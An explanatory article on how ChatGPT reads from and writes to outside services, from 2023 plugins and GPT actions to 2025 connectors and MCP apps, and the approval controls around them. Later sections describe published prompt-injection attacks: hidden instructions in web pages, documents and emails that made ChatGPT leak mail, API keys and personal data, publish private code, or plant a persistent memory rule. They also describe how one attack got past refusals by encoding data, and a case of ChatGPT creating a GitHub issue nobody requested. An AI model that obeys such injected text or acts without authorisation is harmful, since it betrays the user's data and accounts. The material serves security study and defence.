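# Write access for ChatGPT through connectors, apps and custom MCP servers

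## How ChatGPT reads from and writes to other services

OpenAI's ChatGPT can work with information in other online services, such as mail in Gmail, events in Google Calendar, files in Google Drive and code in GitHub. OpenAI calls these links apps, and called them connectors until December 2025. In early 2025, connectors could only read. Apps can now also write, meaning they can create, change, send or delete things in the service, and users can connect ChatGPT to servers that OpenAI neither built nor checked.

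ChatGPT can access someone's calendar through an app, which sends the calendar service a structured request, or through a browser agent, which opens the calendar's web page and clicks. Readers need to understand both routes to compare how closely OpenAI and others have examined them. The app route takes more explaining because most of it happens out of sight.

An everyday request such as "Find the supplier's last email, move our meeting to Thursday and tell them" involves nearly every part of reading from and writing to other services. ChatGPT has to look up the email and the meeting, then move the meeting and message the supplier, using both an email service and a calendar service.

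### Connecting the accounts

ChatGPT can't use Gmail or Google Calendar until the user connects them. The user picks the app in ChatGPT's settings, signs in on Google's own page, and reviews and approves a list of permissions. This process uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another limited access to an account without handing over the password. Google then issues a token, a string of characters that ChatGPT's systems attach to later requests as proof of the user's consent.

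According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT never receives the password, and the token stays out of the text that the model reads. OpenAI reasons that an attacker who manipulates the model will struggle to extract a credential the model never had. That is sensible, but it protects only the credential, and a manipulated model can still use the access that the credential provides.

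What the token allows depends on its scopes, the named permissions Google attaches to it. OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, the Chinese edition of a help page on Google data, lists `gmail.modify` for Gmail, `calendar.events` for the calendar, and read-only scopes for Google Contacts. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Google describes the Gmail scope as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". The only action this scope excludes is permanently deleting emails without first moving them to the trash.

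A single grant covers both reading and sending mail. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, users can choose which Google apps to connect, but on Google's screen they must approve every permission requested for those apps. Someone who only wants ChatGPT to search their mail must still give it Google-level permission to send. Google may require apps that use certain sensitive scopes to pass a verification process, and it requires a security assessment for apps that store or transmit restricted data on their servers.

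### The list of tools

The language model inside ChatGPT produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. ChatGPT therefore gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the model can request by name. When the model writes such a request, known as a tool call, software outside the model sends it to the service and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and continues.

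Many apps get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. ChatGPT sends the server a request for its list, and the server replies with one definition per tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a definition contains:

- a name, which identifies the tool;
- a description of what it does, in ordinary language;
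- an input schema, which sets out the fields that a call should contain and their types;
- optionally, an output schema for the answer, and annotations about the tool's behaviour.

The sample tool in a later edition of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification is named `get_weather`. It has a one-sentence description about fetching current weather and an input schema with a field for the location.

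Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which to call and when. A tool's description is a large part of the information the model has for making that choice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, a guide for people who connect their own servers, advises them to include "Use this when…" guidance in descriptions so that the model picks the right tool among similar ones.

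Annotations, by contrast, are labels for the software around the model. One of them, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool that only reads. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). But the server's operator writes the labels, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

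Not every app runs on MCP. OpenAI's logs for administrators separate MCP apps from "service-backed" ones, such as Google's and Microsoft's. This makes little difference to the model, which gets names and inputs either way.

### Four calls

OpenAI publishes short instruction files, called skills, that guide the model's use of particular apps and reveal some of the tool names. OpenAI's *Gmail* skill recommends starting with `search_emails`, which takes the same query syntax as Gmail's search box and returns a summary of each matching message. The first read call uses this tool to find messages from the supplier, newest first. The second follows OpenAI's *Google Calendar* skill and calls `search_events` with an explicit start and end to the search window. The results include the meeting with the supplier, currently on Tuesday. A real run may well need more reads. For instance, the event summary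 lacks the attendees' addresses, so the model has to call `read_event` to get them.

Now come the writes. The call that moves the meeting might have this input:

```json
{
  "event_id": "evt_4821",
  "start": "2026-12-03T10:00:00",
  "end": "2026-12-03T10:30:00",
  "update_scope": "this_instance"
}
```

And the call that tells the supplier:

```json
{
  "to": "anna@supplier.example",
  "subject": "Our meeting on Tuesday",
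  "body": "Could we meet on Thursday at 10:00 instead?"
}
```

The first case uses the `update_event` tool. Its `update_scope` field is real and can also be set to cover a whole series, or one event and everything after it. `send_email` and its `to` field come from an example in OpenAI's whitepaper. The other names and all the values are illustrative.

Before ChatGPT sends a write call, it may show the user an approval prompt. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the prompt as a card that shows the app and the proposed action, with buttons to refuse, allow it once or, in some cases, allow similar actions in future. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive request without showing a card. If the user approves, ChatGPT sends the call with the token, Google checks the token and changes the event, and the model receives a structured result.

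The email is a separate call and can trigger a separate approval card. Nothing in the sequence ensures that either both writes happen or neither does, so a user who approves the calendar change and then refuses the email ends up with a meeting on Thursday and a supplier who still plans to come on Tuesday.

The model ends with a message like "Done, I've moved it and let them know." That message is also model output, and the actual record of what happened is in the calendar and the sent-mail folder. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* similarly warns that, for share trades, neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT establishes that the provider completed the transaction.

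A tutorial in OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* covers a very similar job, finding an email about a project and setting up a meeting. Its sample prompt ends with "Show me everything before creating the event." The model may follow this instruction well or badly. The approval card is a product feature that depends on the settings, not the prompt.

### What has to be true before an action happens

Three separate controls determine whether ChatGPT moves the meeting and sends the email. They are easy to confuse, partly because people call all of them permissions.

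The outermost limit is the access the service has granted. In Google Calendar, ChatGPT can do only what both the granted scopes and the connected account's own permissions allow. If the user cannot edit a colleague's event, neither can the app. A company's Google administrator can also withhold a scope. OpenAI warns that actions needing that scope may then produce an authorisation error, even though ChatGPT still offers them.

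Within that grant, ChatGPT can use only the tools that have been left on. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces (the managed accounts of companies and universities) can enable an app's read actions, its write actions, or individual actions. If `update_event` is off, ChatGPT cannot move the meeting, even though Google would accept the change. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can also restrict the inputs. For example, OpenAI describes a rule that limits `send_email` to addresses in an approved domain. If that domain were the company's own, the email to the supplier would fail even with the scope granted and the tool enabled.

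ChatGPT's settings also control when it must ask for permission. They currently range from a prompt before every read to, for some apps, no prompts at all. According to OpenAI's help pages, these settings do not change what an app can access. Someone who chooses the strictest setting has still given ChatGPT a token that lets it send their mail, and can withdraw the token by disconnecting the account.

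"ChatGPT can send email" may therefore mean that Google would accept the request, that the email tool is available to ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT can send the email without asking for further confirmation. Claims about write access often leave the intended meaning unclear.

### Injected instructions, honest mistakes and dishonest servers

The model reads the supplier's email in the same stream as the user's request, even though somebody else wrote it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model is likely to read, hoping the model will act on them. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to check their calendar and email and find a restaurant. A comment planted on a web page contains instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site.

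OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions from the company and from developers above text in documents, and it monitors for attacks. It does not claim to have eliminated prompt injection, and it tells app developers in its security guidance to assume that prompt injection will reach their server.

With read tools alone, a misled model can't change anything in the mailbox, but it can still misreport what it reads or leak private details. It might wrongly tell the user that the supplier has cancelled, or leave out the message that matters. Leaks can happen because search queries go to whoever runs the server, and a malicious server can log any private details the model puts in them.

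With write tools, a misled model can directly delete an event, share a file or forward a thread, so the damage no longer depends on a user believing a false answer. Write tools also create new ways for data to leak, even through trustworthy services. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, an attacker gets ChatGPT to collect sensitive information from one source and write it into a customer support system where the attacker can see it. OpenAI concludes that trusting the support system's developer does not make this safe, because the attack comes from somewhere else.

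The blog post on annotations describes a reader's proposal for dealing with this. Tools would declare whether they read private data, handle untrusted content or can send information out, and the software would never allow all three in one run. The rule is clear, but the supplier request would break it because it combines a private mailbox, a message from an outsider and a tool that sends email. A great deal of ordinary office work would break it too, so a strict ban would stop many of the tasks for which people connect these accounts. That is why so much depends on the alternative mentioned in the same proposal, explicit approval by a human.

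Things can also go wrong without an attacker. The model may confuse two contacts who are both named Anna, or choose the wrong `update_scope` and move a year of weekly meetings instead of a single meeting. OpenAI's calendar skill tells the model to read the details of a recurring series before editing it and not to infer its pattern from a single event. Similar errors with read tools give the user a wrong answer, and the user can ask again, but a sent email can't be taken back.

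The MCP server itself is also a risk, because anyone can run one and OpenAI does not verify the custom servers that users connect by address. A server's operator can ask for more data than a tool needs. OpenAI gives the example of a flight-booking tool whose schedule lookup requests the user's income, home address and a summary of the conversation. The operator can also label a tool as read-only when it writes, which undermines any approval rule that relies on the label. OpenAI advises users to connect only to servers they know and trust, preferably those that the service provider itself hosts. This helps against dishonest operators, but not against malicious instructions in an email that ChatGPT reads through a trusted server.

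### The same request in a browser

A browser agent operates web pages instead of calling functions such as `update_event`. It receives the current page as an image, text or both, and outputs a small action such as a click, typed text or a scroll. The supplier request, which takes four function calls, would take a browser agent a few dozen steps. It would open Gmail, type the supplier's name into the search box, open the top result, switch to the calendar, find Tuesday's meeting, change the date, save, go back to Gmail, write the message and press Send.

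An app acts with a token and its scopes, while a browser agent typically acts in a session where the user has signed in. The website therefore treats the agent's clicks as the user's own, and the agent can reach any button on the page, including account settings that no app has a tool for. It can also use the many websites that have no app.

Tools and web pages differ more in how much they give the model to read than in the kind of content. A tool returns chosen fields, while a web page includes menus, adverts and whatever else is on the screen. Either way, the model reads the supplier's message, along with any instructions hidden in it.

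An app's write is a single call, so software can hold it and show the user its input for approval before anything happens. In a browser, the click that sends an email has the same form as the click that opens a menu, so the system has to work out from the page which clicks need approval. However, a user can watch a browser agent fill in the message on a familiar screen, whereas an app call appears as a card or as a block of JSON that the user has to expand.

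ChatGPT can have both built-in browsing and apps available in the same conversation, and the user's wording may affect which it uses. OpenAI's developer mode guide suggests telling the model not to use "built-in browsing" when the user wants a particular app instead.

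## Plugins and GPT actions before connectors, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT could send email about two years before it had connectors. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, add-ons through which the model could call outside services. One of the first came from Zapier, a company whose software links web applications. According to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), Zapier's plugin offered more than 50,000 actions, including searching, updating and writing, across over 5,000 apps. Other early partners included Slack, Instacart and OpenTable. Some plugins, such as Expedia's flight search, could not write.

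These plugins share only a name with the plugins of 2026, which are packages of apps and skills.

### How a plugin exposed a service to the model

A plugin began with a web API, a set of addresses (endpoints) that other software can send requests to. The developer described the endpoints and their inputs in a standard format called OpenAPI. A separate file, the manifest, linked to that description and gave the plugin's name and purpose. OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list manager, has one description for humans and another for the model, so a user choosing a plugin might not have seen the text that guided ChatGPT's use of it.

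Users chose their plugins when they started a conversation. ChatGPT then put the documentation for those plugins in the model's context, much as it now does with tool lists from MCP, which arrived 20 months later. Willison (2023), a software developer, had a working plugin that answered questions about a database the day after OpenAI announced plugins.

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's own browsing plugin for ChatGPT could make only GET requests, which normally retrieve something, and not POST requests, which normally submit or change something. This ruled out submitting forms and other "transactional" operations, which OpenAI said carried more security and safety risks. Third-party plugins had no such general limit, and some, such as Zapier's, could write.

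OpenAI knew that this was risky. Its launch post reported that internal and external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to:

- carry out sophisticated prompt injection;
- send fraudulent and spam emails;
- bypass safety restrictions;
- misuse information sent to the plugin.

OpenAI said it was using the findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly what plugins were doing, and justify a gradual release. It described these safeguards only in general terms and did not promise that ChatGPT would ask the user before each write.

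### Web pages that triggered plugins

*Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023) dates the start of the public release of plugins to 12 May 2023. Within a week, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that text read by one plugin could trigger another.

In a mild first example, Rehberger asked ChatGPT to open a web page, and text on the page made it search for flights with Expedia's plugin, without further input from him. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he suggested calling this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after an old attack in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. In both cases the attacker uses the permissions of software that the victim trusts.

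On 19 May Rehberger showed a version of the attack that reached private email. It worked when the user had enabled both Zapier's plugin and WebPilot, a plugin for reading web pages, had given Zapier access to their Gmail account, and asked ChatGPT to open a page containing the attacker's instructions. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, ChatGPT then fetched the latest email through Zapier, summarised it, and had WebPilot load a web address with the summary attached, which sent the summary to the attacker's server. The attacker needed to control only some text on the page, not own it.

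In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack on ChatGPT plugins that extracted private data. The attack changed nothing in the mailbox and sent the data out through an ordinary request to load a page. It illustrates OpenAI's earlier statement that limiting its browser to GET requests would reduce certain risks but not eliminate them.

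In a post that Thacker (2023) reproduced, Rehberger asked OpenAI why there was no "human in the loop", a person who has to approve the action. Zapier added one to its plugin by requiring users to confirm the action on Zapier's own site while signed in. Without the sign-in requirement, an attacker who controlled ChatGPT could have told it to open the confirmation link too.

In the OpenAI forum post *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a plugin developer named Saif complained that the fix, approving each request on Zapier's website, made the product worse to use, and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground. ChatGPT's later approval settings are largely attempts to find one.

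### The plugin that could publish private code

Rehberger next looked for plugins that could do damage through write access. He collected the metadata of all 445 plugins then approved for OpenAI's store and found that 51 used OAuth, which usually meant they acted on a user's account. He tested a few and found more that were open to the same attack. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes one of them, Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub. When ChatGPT read a malicious page through another plugin, the page's instructions could get Chat with Code to create repositories, steal private code and make the user's private repositories public.

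By then, OpenAI's guidance said that it would reject plugins that did not ask for the user's confirmation before taking an action. Chat with Code was in the store even though it could publish private code without asking, which is enough to show that the rule had failed. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing its review process, and said he had contacted the company at least four times about such problems with little or no response. He tested only a handful of the 51 plugins, so his results don't establish how many were vulnerable.

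An accident seems to have led OpenAI to remove the Chat with Code plugin. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, a note attached to a code project, without being asked. Chat with Code was enabled in that conversation, along with a plugin for reading links. OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours after the problem reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News, because the plugin did not require confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Rehberger said other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

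He wanted OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT itself, so that safety would not depend on every developer remembering to add a confirmation step. He also warned that confirming writes would not be enough, because ChatGPT had several ways to send out whatever a plugin had read. One was to display an image whose web address contained the stolen text. In December 2023 OpenAI made ChatGPT check that such addresses were safe before showing the image. Willison thought the fix was incomplete, since the iPhone app did not yet have it and a clever attacker might still get data past the check. Similar leaks recurred with connectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* covers one that OpenAI fixed in December 2025.

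### A wider study of plugin security

In a 2023 study, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner set out a framework for finding security problems systematically, whereas Rehberger worked from one exploit to the next. They treated the user, the plugin and the platform as separate parties, asked what each could do to the others, and sorted the possible attacks into a taxonomy. They applied the framework to OpenAI's plugins because OpenAI had the most mature plugin ecosystem at the time.

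The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study gives two reasons for concern. First, outside developers write the plugins, so a platform should not trust them by default, and similar add-ons had already caused security and privacy problems on other computing platforms. Second, plugins communicate with the model and the user in natural language. A phone's operating system enforces an app's permissions in code, but a plugin's description of its purpose has no fixed meaning, so the model has to interpret it.

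The researchers found real plugins that showed the potential for the attacks in their taxonomy, but this does not establish that the plugins' developers had attacked anyone. Rehberger's demonstrations likewise show only what an attacker could have done to a user with the right plugins enabled. The stray GitHub issue did affect an ordinary user, but apparently no attacker was involved.

### GPT actions and the consequential flag

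In November 2023 OpenAI launched GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could configure for a particular purpose. A builder could give a GPT instructions, reference files, tools such as web search, and actions, which connect it to outside APIs. An action can use no authentication, a secret key or OAuth. Actions use the same OpenAPI format as plugins, so ChatGPT could still write to outside services after the move from plugins to GPTs.

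Plugin users could combine a web reader and an email tool from unrelated developers in one conversation, whereas a GPT's builder chose its actions in advance. Gizmodo suggested that security concerns about plugins may have been part of OpenAI's reason for favouring GPTs. Having the builder choose helps somewhat, but a builder can still create a GPT that both reads web pages and has an action that writes.

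OpenAI also gave builders a way to label risky actions, a field named `x-openai-isConsequential`. It sits beside an individual operation in the OpenAPI file:

```yaml
post:
  operationId: updateTODOs
  x-openai-isConsequential: true
```

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* sets out what each value does:

| Value of the flag | What ChatGPT does |
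|---|---|
| `true` | Asks the user before every run and offers no "always allow" button |
| `false` | Offers the "always allow" button |
| Missing, on a GET request | Treats the operation as `false` |
| Missing, on any other request | Treats the operation as `true` |

Users could choose to stop being asked for approval only if the flag was `false`. Setting it to `false` did not approve anything by itself.

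The defaults are sensible but rough. They treat GET requests as read-only, a convention that a careless or dishonest developer can break. Some harmless searches use POST, and ChatGPT would prompt the user every time for these unless the builder changed the flag.

One builder in the forum thread *Custom GPTs* had made a GPT that sent text to an outside address, and was tired of confirming every message. The prompt began "Custom GPT wants to share this info with…". Another user advised setting the flag to `false`, which would bring up the "always allow" button. The builder's action may have been harmless, but the same edit would have worked for an action that deleted files, and OpenAI's notes describe no check on whether the flag is set correctly. Users could tell from the prompt that information would be sent somewhere, but not what would happen when it arrived.

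In another thread, *Always allow button not displayed*, a user told a builder that the model decided which actions were consequential and that builders could not set this. That contradicts OpenAI's documentation. Microsoft, which adopted the same flag for its 365 Copilot assistant, gave developers a firmer rule that they should set it to `true` for any action with side effects in the outside system.

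The confirmation prompts also broke sometimes. During one fault, GPTs whose actions needed confirmation got stuck, and OpenAI's status page advised people to switch them to "Always allow" for an immediate fix, though this did not work for every affected GPT. This was a poor fix because it removed the safety check, and a user who forgot to change the setting back would have remained without that protection after the fault was over.

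OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that workspace owners can also restrict actions to approved domains, and that a workspace with no approved domains allows no actions. This limits where a request can go even if the builder has mislabelled it and the user has clicked "always allow". Personal accounts had no administrator who could set this restriction.

### The end of plugins and of custom GPTs

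On 19 March 2024, OpenAI stopped letting users install its 2023 plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing plugin conversations stopped working on 9 April. ZDNET's *ChatGPT Plugins are being replaced by GPTs* reports that there were just over 1,000 plugins at their peak, compared with hundreds of thousands of GPTs. It is unclear how many of those GPTs had actions, or how many had actions that could write, so the figures don't show how far write access spread.

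On 11 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and move their creators to the new plugins, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on 26 October. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027.

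A migration tool can copy a GPT's instructions and files into a plugin. According to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI warns creators that the plugin may behave differently from the GPT and that they must share it again with anyone who used the original. Actions do not transfer automatically. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* tells creators to set up and test a replacement, and Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) expects that the replacement will often use a supported connector or an MCP server.

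A builder who moves an action to an MCP server will have to label it again, using annotations such as `readOnlyHint`. The label still comes from whoever built or runs the tool, who may well prefer fewer interruptions, and the user still gives the approval. But which actions need approval has become less fixed. A GPT builder could set one flag to require a prompt on every run. The default for plugins in September 2026 was "Allow low-risk actions", under which ChatGPT asks for approval when it classifies an action as sensitive.

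## Read-only connectors in the first eight months of 2025

About a year after it closed plugins, OpenAI began linking ChatGPT to outside services again, this time through connectors that could only read from them. Custom GPTs could still write to outside services through actions, and from July 2025 ChatGPT agent, a browser agent, could fill in forms on websites.

Since May 2024, people on paid plans had been able to upload files to a conversation directly from Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive, choosing each file themselves. With a connector, ChatGPT searches the account and chooses what to open, so it may read documents that the user has forgotten about or that somebody else wrote.

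### From Google Drive to Gmail

The first file connector was a test version for Google Drive on the Team plan, which OpenAI now calls Business. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new software features, reported it on 27 March 2025 and expected the rollout to take a few weeks. According to VentureBeat, once administrators connected Google Drive, ChatGPT could search a company's documents by meaning and link to them in its answers. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Reveals What Business Users Are Asking for Most* (2025) explains that OpenAI was responding to demand from business customers.

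The GitHub connector followed on 8 May, but only for deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT works through many sources by itself and writes a report with citations. The table combines that March report with dates from OpenAI's general release notes and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The last column shows whether each connector was available to users of Plus and Pro, the paid plans for individuals, in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK.

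| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT could read | Plans | Plus and Pro in the EEA, Switzerland and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Google Drive, in chat | Team | Does not apply |
| 8 May | GitHub, in deep research | Plus, Pro, Team | From 15 May |
| 12 May | SharePoint and OneDrive, in deep research | Plus, Pro, Team | No |
| 15 May | Dropbox, in deep research | Plus, Pro, Team | No |
| 4 June | Eleven services, including Gmail, Outlook and Google Calendar, in deep research | Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu | No |
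| 4 June | Custom MCP servers, in deep research | Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu | Not stated |
| 4 June | Google Drive, SharePoint, Dropbox and Box, in chat | Enterprise, Edu | Does not apply |
| 24 June | The same four and OneDrive, in chat | Pro | No |
| 24 July | Canva and Notion, in chat and deep research; HubSpot and custom MCP servers, in chat | Pro, Enterprise, Edu | No |
| 11 August | Further services in chat, such as Microsoft Teams | Plus, Pro, Enterprise, Edu | No |
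| 12 August | Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, in chat | Pro | Yes |
| 13 August | The same three Google services, in chat | Plus | Yes |
| 28 August | The same three and GitHub, in chat | Enterprise, Edu | Does not apply |

Some of these releases took days or weeks to reach everyone. On Enterprise and Edu plans, connectors were off until an administrator enabled them. From 28 August, administrators could also choose which roles could use them.

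OpenAI released the Gmail and Google Calendar connectors twice, first for deep research and then, in August, for chat. In deep research, users had to enable each connector and select it again for every new request. In chat, ChatGPT would use the connectors automatically whenever they seemed relevant. OpenAI later said of connectors in general that users no longer needed to turn them on in every new chat. This was more convenient, but users no longer decided each time whether a question justified letting ChatGPT search their email.

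Both sets of OpenAI's notes describe bringing information from the Google services into conversations, and neither mentions writing anything back. They don't support reports that the August connectors could send mail or create calendar events. When OpenAI let users send email from a chat in June 2026, it announced this as a new feature. But the 2025 notes don't list the OAuth scopes that ChatGPT requested, so ChatGPT may already have had Google's permission to send mail, even though it had no tool for doing so.

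### Search and fetch

The June release also let people connect their own servers through MCP. On Team, Enterprise and Edu plans, only administrators could do this, and they could then publish the connector to everyone in the workspace. Pro users could do it for themselves.

An MCP server can normally offer any tools its developer likes. OpenAI required these servers to offer two read-only tools with fixed names, `search` and `fetch`. MCPBundles' *OpenAI's MCP Integration Requirements* notes that each accepts a single piece of text:

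| Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | A query | A list of matches, each with an identifier, a title and a web address |
| `fetch` | An identifier from that list | The full text of the document, with its title and address |

Suppose a manager asks deep research why customers are cancelling. ChatGPT might call `search` with "cancellation reasons", choose three results by their titles, and call `fetch` once for each. It reads the three documents and cites their URLs in its report. It can repeat these steps with new queries as it learns more.

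ChatGPT still requested the server's full list of tools, as MCP prescribes, but deep research would not use additional tools such as `create_ticket`. According to the documentation for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, ChatGPT also rejected any server that lacked either of the two required tools. This check didn't always work well. In *How to set up a remote MCP server*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported error messages about servers that followed the specification and went on to work.

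The restriction protected well against mistakes and prompt injection as long as the server's operator was honest. If a misled model sent "delete the old invoices" to an ordinary search tool, the tool would only look for documents containing those words. The restriction was much weaker against a dishonest operator, who could build a `search` tool that also changed a record, because ChatGPT could check a tool's name and input format but not its code.

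OpenAI does not seem to have given a reason for the limit. Its *MCP connector interest form* came closest. It invited developers to build "search connectors" for deep research, with the stated aim of letting models read, reason about and cite outside data, and promised support for other uses in the future. This suggests that OpenAI built the feature for research first and planned to extend it. Caution about write access may also have played a part, but the form doesn't mention it.

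MCPBundles, which writes for people who build such servers, defended the two-tool design, arguing that it let ChatGPT explore any data source in the same way, without special code for each. Developers in the forum thread were less happy. Several asked whether OpenAI would allow other tools, and one asked why it didn't, but no reply gave OpenAI's reason. Another recommended giving up on connectors and linking an automation service to a custom GPT through actions. The restriction therefore did little to keep writes out of ChatGPT, since anyone who wanted them could use actions, which were older than connectors.

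OpenAI extended custom servers to ordinary chat on 24 July, and it opened their other tools to users in September through developer mode.

### Data that left through an image

In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated that an attacker could steal data through the read-only Google Drive connector.

Zenity's attack required a victim who had connected Google Drive to ChatGPT and uploaded a document from the attacker. The document looked normal but contained instructions in tiny white text. When the victim asked for a summary, ChatGPT followed those instructions instead. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, ChatGPT searched the victim's Drive for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access online services, and then displayed an image whose web address contained the keys. Loading the image sent the keys to the attacker.

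OpenAI's 2023 check on image addresses blocked Zenity's first attempt. But ChatGPT still accepted images hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, where customers can log every request for their files, including any data in the address. Zenity put its image there and obtained the keys.

The choice of API keys matters because a key may let its holder make changes as well as read data. An attacker could use a stolen key to write to another service without going through ChatGPT, and the Drive connector's read-only status would not prevent this.

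In Zenity's account of the Drive attack, nothing happens until the victim uploads the attacker's file. Zenity calls the attack "0click" because the victim needn't click on anything after that. TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT* (2025) made it sound easier, reporting that it required only the victim's email address, which may be enough to send someone the file. Zenity also uses the name AgentFlayer for a wider set of attacks on several companies' AI agents, so some reports may have combined details from different attacks.

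Zenity argued that the method would work with any connected service. This is plausible, but Zenity demonstrated it only with Google Drive in its post. Zenity also didn't say there whether or when OpenAI blocked the Azure route.

### Data that left from OpenAI's servers

Radware, another security company, found an attack that didn't need the victim to upload anything. It worked when the user had connected Gmail to deep research and enabled web browsing. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions and waited until the user asked deep research to look into their recent emails.

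Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which deep research read the attacker's email along with the others. It took an employee's name and address from a separate message about personnel matters, then included them in the URL of a web page it opened on the attacker's server. ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation or show the user anything.

One of the tools involved read email and the other read web pages, so neither could write in the ordinary sense. But a request for a web page can carry information out, as it did in Rehberger's attack on the 2023 plugins. Removing a connector's write tools does not prevent this if ChatGPT can also open pages chosen by an attacker.

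In Zenity's attack the user's device requested the image, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its staff's computers and network could not see the data leave. Radware also found no check, like the one for images, that restricted which addresses deep research could open.

Radware needed several attempts to get the attack to work. ChatGPT refused a plain request to send out the data, and also refused one disguised as coming from the user. Later versions got it to open the page, but without including the data. Radware eventually got the data past the remaining safeguards by having the model encode it first, and reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests. According to Radware's separate advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), a simpler version worked about half the time. Radware doesn't give the number of runs for either version. The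 100% success rate is for a carefully refined email in an inbox that the researchers had prepared, so it doesn't measure how likely an ordinary user was to lose data.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, two weeks after OpenAI added Gmail to deep research. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

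The advisory recommends that companies start with read-only analysis and give an assistant separate permissions, and even separate accounts, for reading and for acting. This would limit the harm from many attacks, but ShadowLeak would still have worked unless the company also counted opening a web page as acting. OpenAI's later Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, addresses this more directly by restricting ChatGPT's access to the web and to outside services.

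### How Radware got around the fix

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them. This should have prevented ChatGPT from leaking stolen data by adding it to a web address.

On 26 September 2025 Radware reported a way around the new rule. The attacker's email supplied a large set of complete links, and ChatGPT leaked the data through which ones it opened and in what order, without breaking the rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several attacks that used this channel. Unlike ShadowLeak, they didn't require the victim to use deep research, only to have Gmail connected and ask ChatGPT for help with something in it.

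One version of the attack continued after the conversation ended. It required the victim to share a file from the attacker with ChatGPT once. The file's instructions made ChatGPT save a rule to its memory, which stores facts about the user for later chats. Under this rule, ChatGPT would read a particular email from the attacker every time the user sent a message, and carry out the email's instructions before replying. OpenAI had tried to prevent such combinations of memory and connectors by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connector, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and open Gmail afterwards.

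The researchers also used a file to alter a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, after which ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice. Such an attack could hurt someone without sending any data out. The Gmail connector remained read-only, but ChatGPT could write to its own memory, and neither OpenAI's limits on connectors nor a user's care in choosing them applied to those writes.

In another version, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server then sent the same malicious email to each address. This could spread the attack through an organisation even though ChatGPT sent no email itself. If ChatGPT had been able to send email, the messages might have come from the victim's own account, and colleagues would have had less reason to distrust them.

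Bugcrowd, through which Radware submitted its report, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. For most of that time, ChatGPT users could also turn on developer mode and connect servers with write tools, though Radware's demonstrations did not need any. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

### Whether anyone used these attacks

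An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor probably presents a demonstration as a real theft. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data theft "had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix. But the monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, and Radware's own post describes only the researchers' tests. Radware's press release (2026) describes what the flaw "could" do to companies.

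The researchers reported no victims outside their own tests. That is weak evidence that there were none, particularly for the two attacks that ran on OpenAI's servers, because those left almost no traces for users or their employers to find. OpenAI would be better able to check its records for suspicious requests, but Radware did not report whether OpenAI had done so.

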